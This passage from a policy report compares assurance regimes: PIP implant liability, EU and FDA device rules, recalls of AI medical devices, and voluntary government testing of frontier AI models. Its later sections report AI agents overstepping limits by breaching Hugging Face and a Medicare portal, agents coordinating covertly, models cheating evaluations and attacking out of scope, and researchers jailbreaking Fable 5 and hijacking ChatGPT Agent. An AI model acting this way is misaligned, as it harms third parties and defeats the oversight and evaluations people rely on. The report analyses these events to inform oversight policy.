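The 2023 ruling did not settle the damages because the Aix court had contradicted itself. It had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although PIP began the fraud in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the anomaly in November 2004. The Paris court had made the opposite error by limiting the certifier's responsibility to the period from September 2006, according to 20 Minutes' *Prothèses PIP*.

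Claimants also had to prove which implant they had received. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that the court accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. Shavell had such practical obstacles in mind when he argued that many victims never bring a successful suit.

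The January 2026 judgment awarded 371 women, most of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Earlier payments had been advances. If all 13,456 women whose claims the Aix court accepted received amounts in that range, the total would be between €81 million and €632 million.

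Sums that large could change how a certifier works, and they come from a party that can pay when the manufacturer is bankrupt. But they could have had little influence on the auditors who visited PIP in 2004, because no court had yet explained a notified body's duties. The outcome also depends on the country, because the EU's highest court left the conditions for liability to national law. German courts had consistently rejected claims against TÜV Rheinland before they referred Schmitt's case, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, and she lost in June 2017.

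Later rulings have made the risk of liability clearer for certifiers in France. In two rulings from 2024, the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable, because it should have carried out inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

### The 2017 regulation and the shortage of notified bodies

The EU tightened its oversight of manufacturers while the lawsuits were still under way. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and compare the raw materials each manufacturer bought with the products it made. In 2017 the EU adopted a medical device regulation that made unannounced audits mandatory, though only once every five years. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so at least one such audit would have fallen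 within it.

The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. A member state must now assess applicants together with experts from the Commission and other member states. Existing notified bodies had to apply again, and many were slow to qualify or gave up. Meanwhile, manufacturers needed new certificates for devices they had been selling for years, and many of those devices required more clinical evidence than before.

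The EU had too few evaluators for the work. By October 2022 the 36 notified bodies designated under the regulation had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. Most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, so hospitals risked losing devices that had nothing wrong with them. The EU had already postponed the start of the regulation from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2023 it extended the deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the others, provided manufacturers met certain conditions.

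A strict licensing rule thus led to fewer examinations than intended because evaluation capacity did not keep up. An authority in that position must either block useful products or let them stay on sale without the new examination. The EU let them stay. This was probably right for devices with a good record, but it allowed some devices to remain on the market more than ten years after the EU had decided that the old rules were too weak.

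In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after a maximum of five years, and notified bodies would review devices periodically. The proposal would also largely limit unannounced audits to cases with a specific reason for concern. That would free auditors' time for devices that need more attention, but it would bring back some of the weakness that PIP exploited. Auditors can miss a reason for concern, as TÜV Rheinland did in PIP's purchasing records.

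### Comparing recalls of approved and cleared devices

In May 2000, the FDA refused to let PIP sell its silicone implants in the United States, but no one told TÜV Rheinland. PIP changed the gel two years later, so the refusal is not evidence that the FDA would have caught the fraud. Researchers have mostly studied how well American approval works by comparing recalls, in which a manufacturer removes or corrects a device.

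Early studies suggested that approved devices were much safer than cleared ones. Of the 113 most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, 80 (71%) involved cleared devices, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on the American and European systems. Many critics concluded that the FDA should demand clinical trials more often.

Dubin and colleagues pointed out that this comparison does not account for the number of devices of each kind. Cleared devices outnumber approved ones by about 90 to one, so they would account for almost all recalls even if both kinds were equally safe. The researchers instead took 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017 and followed them until the end of 2019.

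| | Cleared | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| With at least one recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| With a recall in the most serious class | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

After allowing for time on the market, approved devices were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of cleared devices, and at 7.3 times the rate for the most serious recalls. Cleared devices still accounted for 97% of all recalls because there were many more of them.

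The estimated chance of a very serious recall depends heavily on what counts as a device. After the FDA approves a device, the manufacturer can ask it to accept modifications, sometimes dozens. Dubin and colleagues counted only the original device, because the FDA lists every recall under the original even if a later modification caused it. They found a chance of about 6%. An earlier study found a chance of 0.45%, but it counted nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years, probably because it included modifications. Neither count is obviously wrong, because a heavily modified device can be almost a new product.

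Even a perfect count of recalls would not show whether clinical trials make devices safer. The FDA reserves approval for high-risk devices, so a pacemaker may have more recalls than a wheelchair and still be far safer than it would have been without a trial. Approved devices also tend to be studied more after they go on sale, which makes their faults easier to find. A better test would compare similar devices that took different routes to market, but the FDA assigns routes by risk, so few such pairs exist.

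### The FDA's recall power

The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. It must first order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and offer the company a hearing. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) found that the FDA had used this power four times since receiving it in 1990, and not since 1992.

| How the recall began, fiscal years 2020–2024 | Recalls |
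|---|---|
| The manufacturer found the problem | 3,788 |
| The FDA found a violation and the manufacturer then acted | 145 |
| The FDA formally requested a recall | 1 |
| The FDA ordered a recall | 0 |

These figures could mean that the threat of an order works so well that the FDA never has to issue one. Manufacturers also have other reasons to recall a dangerous device, including lawsuits and their reputation with hospitals. But the figures would look much the same if the FDA were reluctant to use its power and companies recalled only the devices they wanted to, because they leave out recalls that should have happened but didn't.

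Individual cases suggest that the FDA can be slow. In 2023 an FDA investigator found that a blanket for warming patients with hypothermia had overheated and burned people, and that the manufacturer had not reported the burns as the law required. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began a recall nine months later, in December.

A company that recalls a device voluntarily also controls how it does so. FDA officials told GAO that they can recommend changes to the company's plan, such as whom to warn and how, but cannot require them. If the agency finds that a recall has failed, it can escalate to a formal request, an order or a court injunction. But its staff often skip the visits and progress reports that would show whether a recall is working, because they do not have time. The FDA tried to add four people to this work, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025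 left three posts unfilled, and the agency cancelled the contract for the fourth.

### Finding faults after a device is on sale

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare failures, and no test before sale can detect a change the manufacturer makes afterwards. Regulators therefore rely on post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analysing data on failures and injuries once a product is in use. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report dangerous malfunctions. The FDA told GAO that it receives and reviews between two and four million reports a year.

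The system depends on companies reporting problems with their own products. ProPublica reports that before the Dutch company Philips began recalling its breathing machines in 2021, it had received thousands of complaints about them that it did not send to the FDA. The FDA could not investigate complaints it had not received. The recall covered more than 15 million devices, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has since received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines, though such reports do not prove that a machine caused a death.

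Reports are even less informative for devices that contain AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports linked to 823 cleared AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Every report omitted the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Two reports recorded a death, and in both the reporter said the device was not to blame.

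The few devices with many reports may not be the worst ones. Babic and colleagues note that the makers of these devices may be more diligent about reporting, and that no one can calculate a device's failure rate without knowing how often people use it.

The reporting form covers malfunctions, injuries and deaths, which suits a pump that stops or an implant that breaks. AI can fail without any event that looks like a malfunction. Suppose a program that reads mammograms misses 8 cancers in 100 at the hospitals where its maker tested it, and 14 in 100 at a hospital with older scanners. Radiologists there expect it to miss some cancers, so no single miss would show them that the rate is higher. To find that out, someone would have to follow up hundreds of patients and compare the two rates, which the FDA's system does not require a hospital to do.

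### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Almost all AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market by clearance, which often requires no test on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the FDA has cleared 1,357 of them, and its main complaint is that only three were tested on patient outcomes. It adds that a chain of clearances can hide a lack of evidence, since a new device can be cleared for its resemblance to an earlier one that may never have been clinically tested either.

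Two studies have examined whether manufacturers recall AI devices more often when no one has tested them clinically. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for cleared devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period.

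*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 devices from the same FDA list and found a similar pattern in the raw figures.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of the gap disappeared when the model accounted for other differences. For a typical device with no safety reports, it put the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, roughly 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, overlap almost completely. Whether a device included hardware mattered more, as manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

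The two studies overlap too much to count as independent confirmation, and they disagree about how large the effect is, so its size remains uncertain. Careful manufacturers may also be more likely both to run a clinical study and to build a good product. If so, requiring every company to run one would prevent fewer recalls than one would expect from the raw figures. On the other hand, a clinical study can keep a bad device off the market, and recall data exclude devices that never went on sale.

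The FDA has an effective sanction, since it can keep any of these devices off the market if the device fails the test for its route. But to pass the clearance test, a device mainly has to resemble an earlier one. A program can pass and still perform badly on patients unlike those in its test data. TÜV Rheinland's power over PIP was limited in the same way. It could have ended PIP's European sales by withdrawing the certificate, but its auditors examined the company's procedures and paperwork, which PIP kept in good enough order to pass.

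Surveillance has to catch the problems that testing misses, and for AI devices it seems to catch few. Ren and colleagues searched for reports of problems in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no report in either. The search may have missed some reports because the device names didn't match, but in many cases the recall was probably the first public sign of a fault. The other 860 devices were not recalled, and for most of them the records are too sparse to tell a safe device from one whose failures no one has noticed.

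## Government testing of AI models by voluntary agreement

In May 2026 the White House considered treating frontier models much as the FDA treats new drugs. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process that would allow public release only after safety testing (Jordamøn, 2026, *LLMs on Lockdown*). But the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June made testing voluntary, as it already was in the UK. In both countries, a government institute tests the most capable models with their developers' agreement.

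### The two institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has about 100 staff and priority access to a publicly funded computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement.

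| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | About $10 million in 2026 |
| Work completed | More than 30 models tested by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Access before release | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

The figures for completed work from AISI and from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* are not directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations.

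Voluntary agreements can give government testers very good access. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. A tester who has only the public version may not be able to tell whether a model is incapable of a dangerous task or refuses to do it. If it refuses, its safety depends on the safeguards, which CAISI can then test separately.

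Even with full access, the tests are hard to get right. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. It has also found that a model's measured ability rises when testers let it use more computing power, so a test that allows too little can make a model look safer than it is. Testing can also create hazards. In one of AISI's cyber tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

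### The agreements of May 2026 and the June order

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its Biden-era agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among their purposes.

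The June order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release AI models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Developers who choose to take part are to submit certain cutting-edge models to a group of federal agencies 30 days before release. Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*). Technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

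The order's compulsory measures apply to the government, not to AI developers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, must issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian government systems. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting crimes committed with AI. A developer that declines the review faces no penalty under the order.

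Responsibility for testing is also less clear than before. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the US-based Center for AI Safety, notes that the order divides the work among several security bodies, including CISA and the National Security Agency, instead of giving CAISI the central role. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that much of the government's technical expertise is in CAISI and that the new framework may build on its evaluations. Dividing the work could bring in secret intelligence that CAISI lacks, but it could also leave a finding with people who do not understand it, as happened inside the FAA with MCAS.

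### Fixes after government testing

In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and it attacked the product after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two security flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and this attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI cites the work as an example of rapid feedback that improved security.

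Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to misuse its models. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities, some before release and some after. Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen the filters.

These are good examples of evaluation improving safety without legal force. The companies apparently did not know about the flaws, and fixing them probably cost little compared with delaying a product. An attack on customers would also have embarrassed the companies. But both accounts come from the developers, which have little reason to publish a finding they ignored. Nobody outside the companies and the institutes can say what share of findings led to a fix.

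### The export order on Fable 5

Weeks after the voluntary order, the government forced Anthropic to make a more disruptive correction. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model.

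Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls for this kind of purpose.

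The order produced a fix in 18 days, but it may have been disproportionate. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in the report. If that is right, the government took a product away from all its users over a capability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The Center for AI Safety took the possible danger more seriously, arguing that if people could easily bypass the safeguards, the risk might be as large as those that prompt intervention in other technologies.

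Anthropic also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a bypass. The NRC similarly lacked a clear rule at Davis-Besse on how much evidence justified a shutdown. Anthropic proposed rating each bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A scale like this would make a finding easier to act on, whether the response was voluntary or required.

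After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It had already been working with the government for ten weeks, so it might have promised some of this anyway. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that receives such a request can no longer be sure it is free to refuse, so American cooperation since June 2026 is weaker evidence that evaluation works without enforcement. As Rees argued about nuclear peer review, a voluntary scheme may depend on a regulator that everyone knows could step in.

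### The British tests of OpenAI's Astra models

AISI published its results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI began to release the model. It had tested the model before release, in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Even after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions, the model occasionally crossed them.

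AISI warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but thought it might also attempt the same thing outside one. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, so the results describe what could happen if those safeguards failed.

OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. Its safety overview for the model stated that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be correct, because the two organisations ran different tests under different conditions. But someone who had read only OpenAI's overview would not have expected Astra to do more than four times worse than its predecessor in a serious test. This strongly supports AISI's case for independent evaluators. On 9 September, before AISI published, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),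 which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI wrote that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

It is hard to identify any change OpenAI made because of AISI's finding. The company had already concluded from its own investigation that Astra reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI said this called for safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. That conclusion is enough to explain its release safeguards without AISI's finding.

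AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra took longer but succeeded in every run it finished. GPT-6 Astra had been in use, behind its safeguards, since September, but AISI did not report the result until December.

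OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* ("OpenAI's new AI model"), the company replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public version had stricter safeguards, and that wider access required a further security review.

Much of the official response was advice to potential victims. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. AISI had also given its results to the prime minister before he said it was time to draw a clear line to preserve human control over AI. An evaluation can be useful even if the developer changes nothing, because officials can use it to warn the people at risk and inform ministers. But warnings shift the cost of the hazard onto the people warned. A hospital,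 for example, may have to replace its old computers because of a danger it did not create, and may not have the money.

### Decisions that developers make alone

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its first Astra results, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do. No authority had ordered OpenAI to hold the model back, and the decision meant giving up a flagship product while rivals were releasing theirs. This is the strongest evidence that a developer will act on a bad test result even when doing so is expensive.

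OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time, however. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and federal investigators and customers were paying close attention. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra was available by the end of November. Only OpenAI could decide whether the newer model was safe enough. A New York Times investigation found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

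A developer can also change its own rules for when to pause development. Anthropic once pledged in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

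There is a reasonable argument for the change. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer £500 million if its rivals carried on, because customers would leave, but only £100 million if every developer paused. A company that pledges alone risks the larger loss and may lose the market to less careful rivals, whereas a law binding every developer would limit each one's loss to £100 million. But a pledge to pause only matters when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic could withdraw its pledge without anyone's permission.

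Companies have also kept their shared promises unevenly. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score (OpenAI) | 83% |
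| Average overall score | A little over 50% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero for protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The researchers relied on what the companies had made public, so some of the low scores for protecting weights may reflect undisclosed measures rather than weak security. But outsiders have little reason for confidence in a promise if the company discloses too little for them to check it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, graded seven companies on a broader set of safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+.

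### The White House Accord

Three years after the Biden commitments, Trump obtained new ones. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. CNA reported that on 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates for putting these controls in place.

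| Layer | What it is for | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
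| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". A company could miss every date without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a public promise to the president.

Supporters see this as an advantage. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that companies earn trust through safety, a version of the case for leaving enforcement to customers. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that large companies could use safety rules to keep out smaller competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord was also quick.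 The companies set dates for external auditors about two months after signing, whereas legislation might have taken years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start". In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should make such rules law and apply them equally to all frontier developers. Baker Botts reports that some commentators doubt whether the controls are strict or clear enough, and notes that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the accord is written as if on behalf of companies that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them. Deployers far outnumber signatories and may not adopt it.

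The auditing arrangements are a more serious weakness. The companies will write the standards together, hire the auditors and receive the auditors' reports through their own boards. The reports do not go to the government or the public under any of the four layers. Gujarat's auditors also worked for the plants they examined, but a regulator there received the reports and could close a plant. The board committees are supposed to be independent, which may help, but directors answer to shareholders who want the next model released.

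The schedule is also a problem because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. The board committees aim to review compliance by the day those standards are due, so they may have little to examine at their first meetings. Later audits could be much more informative if the companies write precise standards and publish the results.

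The accord could still have some legal effect. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it was already investigating several AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company might therefore face action under existing law if it publicly claimed to have working controls when its auditor had found otherwise. That would punish the false claim rather than the unsafe model, and a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

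Cooperation also brings a legal risk. Crowell & Moring notes that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. This could discourage the signatories from agreeing to the most protective measure, a joint delay when tests go badly. A law requiring the delay would reduce that risk.

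## The 2026 breaches by AI agents: what followed without a licensing law

In the summer before the White House Accord, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, broke into the computers of outside organisations. Most of the known breaches happened while developers were testing or training the agents. The developers needed no licence for this work, and no regulator supervised it. Any correction had to come from the companies, from public pressure or from laws written for other purposes.

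### The breaches

Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that the most serious breach OpenAI had identified at the time was at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models with reduced safeguards, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model.

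About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it took non-public files from a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI identified the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training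 runs, then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | By 12 August |
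| The victim learned of it | By 16 July | 11 September |
| The public learned of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the prime minister |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and had already cancelled the login credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

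Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. That would explain a delay of a few days better than the four weeks between the internal record and the email. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and did not mention the breach. Kwon said Altman did not know about it, although others in the company did, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Senior people at Boeing and TEPCO also said that crucial warnings never reached them.

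At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cyber tests, the earliest in April. It found the breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, and attributed the breach to a mistake by Irregular, the independent firm running the test. In these cases, the evaluations themselves created the hazard.

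### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

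Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the review to the week of 7 to 13 July. But the behaviour that led to the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed these failures itself. Still, no outsider was responsible for finding out why its staff had not acted in May or June, which a regulator would probably have investigated first.

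METR afterwards said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to run every model involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The reader suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not offer it voluntarily. The board can demand evidence but cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, so this proposal would make evaluation compulsory but add little enforcement.

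### Pauses and new monitoring

OpenAI made several expensive changes that no authority had ordered. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August. On 25 September, after an agent in training had reached a public chatbot, it announced a broader pause covering all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

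OpenAI also added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online without permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company extended its search for past breaches back to November 2025 and said it would tell affected parties immediately in future. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, and the search was costing over $500,000 a day.

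This is far more than the cheap repairs that followed most government tests. But OpenAI alone decided how long the pauses lasted and whether the new safeguards were good enough. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, FirstEnergy had to satisfy the NRC before it could restart the reactor.

The first corrections also did not prevent another escape. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, set out plans for tighter network controls, more monitoring and a better incident response. The agent reached the public chatbot less than a month later. OpenAI may not have had time to put the whole plan in place, but it continued training in the meantime.

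### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC had taken early steps towards an investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October and confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It also plans to question senior executives.

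The FTC can use a subpoena to get access that the company cannot limit, as it limited METR's to one week in July. The agency's legal powers are less suited to the breaches. To prove a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The known victims were mostly companies and government bodies, so the FTC may find it easier to show that a developer misled its customers about its safeguards, if the documents support that.

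Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, rejects the idea that an agent can "break loose" and leave no one responsible. He thinks the developer or the user can be responsible. President Trump and his advisers have cited agencies such as the FTC and the Justice Department as a reason not to write new AI rules. Those two agencies can punish a company after a breach, but neither had set a standard for running such tests safely.

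The inquiry could also affect voluntary evaluation. Mint reports that the FTC planned to demand information from METR as well as the developers. This may be the quickest way to learn what METR's investigators saw. But developers who expect the FTC to obtain an evaluator's notes may give future evaluators less access, unless the law requires them to provide it.

### Australia's proposed law

Australia's response went furthest towards a new assurance regime. On 12 October a parliamentary committee advised the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies that train new models in Australia to be required to give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

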